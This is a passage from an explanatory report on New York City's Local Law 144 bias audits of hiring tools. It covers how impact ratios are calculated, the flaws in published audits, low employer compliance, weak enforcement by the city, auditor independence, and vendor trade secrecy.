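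The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most selected group. In an example from Gerchick and colleagues, a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.50 = 0.8, the four-fifths mark in the federal Uniform Guidelines. But the city sets no minimum ratio, and JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* notes that employers don't have to act on the result.

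Local Law 144 doesn't require an audit to test whether the tool predicts job performance. A tool that picked candidates by lottery would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Unlike the Guidelines, the law never requires an employer with a low ratio to show that its method is valid. An auditor can't answer any of the four audit questions from selection rates, since calculating them doesn't involve the labels or the training sample.

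For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) work for Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits. In *Local Law 144*, they argue that the median comparison can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half of 1,000 men and half of 1,000 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews the top 100 and 80 are men, the selection rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

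### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. About 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real candidates. At least one report used scores from a random number generator, so its results were unrelated to the tool.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Suppose the example above had 50 more applicants, who didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150 = 27% and their impact ratio 0.53. If the tool selected them all instead, the ratio would be 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. This is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data won't all belong to one group.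 When the researchers assumed that these applicants had the same makeup as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that nearly all audits in an earlier, smaller collection had impact ratios above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues put the share of individual ratios above 0.8 at 96%, yet 53% of the audits in their own collection had at least one ratio below 0.8. These results are compatible because each audit contains many ratios. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios would have a 56% chance of including at least one low ratio. A single low ratio is therefore weak evidence of discrimination, especially for a small group.

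### Why few employers published audits

In a study by Wright and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use identical software and have different duties, depending on how they describe their hiring process. Outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one it doesn't cover, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

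Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a published audit could help rejected applicants bring a far more expensive discrimination case. If employers with bad results publish less often, the public audits will make hiring tools look fairer than they are.

The State Comptroller reviewed the law's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received very few. Of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller found at least 17 potential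 problems in the same audits.

All 32 companies had already published audits, so neither review could show how many employers should have published one and hadn't.

According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Because most test calls were misdirected, the lack of complaints is poor evidence that employers are complying.

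Enforcement may be getting stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from DCWP under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who has more money and staff. But DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026), which covers new rules planned up to June 2027, includes no changes to the rules on hiring tools. According to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law taking effect in October 2027 requires employers to notify candidates but not to commission audits, although courts may consider evidence of testing for bias.

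### Independence, cost and trade secrets

Under Local Law 144, an auditor can't have a financial stake in the employer, but the employer chooses and pays the auditor. Critics worry that companies will shop around for a favorable opinion. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that gave tools a "pass" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and they found no published report in which that auditor had failed a tool. Clients could keep failing reports to themselves, so this doesn't prove the auditor was lenient.

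Supporters of private audits can reply that companies also pay the accountants who check their books, and that an understaffed city department couldn't audit every tool itself. Licensing auditors would address part of the concern, as would requiring employers to file every report with the city, including unfavorable ones. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) lists disagreement about who should count as an auditor among the obstacles auditors face, along with restricted access to data and uncertainty over which fairness measure to use.

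The city lets employers pool their records for an audit if they use the same tool. This spreads the cost and helps small employers, which may have too few applicants of their own for a useful comparison. But employers set different cutoff scores, so a tool can treat groups unequally at one company even if it treats them equally across the pool. Readers of a pooled audit often can't tell whether it includes any applicants to the employer that posted it.

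Trade secrecy limits what auditors can examine. Most employers lease their software, and Wright and colleagues note that these employers and their auditors usually cannot see the vendor's training data. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not developers based elsewhere. Vendors have reason to resist disclosure because competitors could copy a model, applicants could learn to game it, and the training data contain other people's personal details. Letting auditors test the model through a remote connection would address some of these concerns.

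These reasons are much weaker when an auditor asks only what the label records. A dishonest claimant might find it useful to know which features Britain's model for benefit advances uses, but would gain little from learning whether a "yes" in its training data meant proven fraud or any inaccuracy in the claim.
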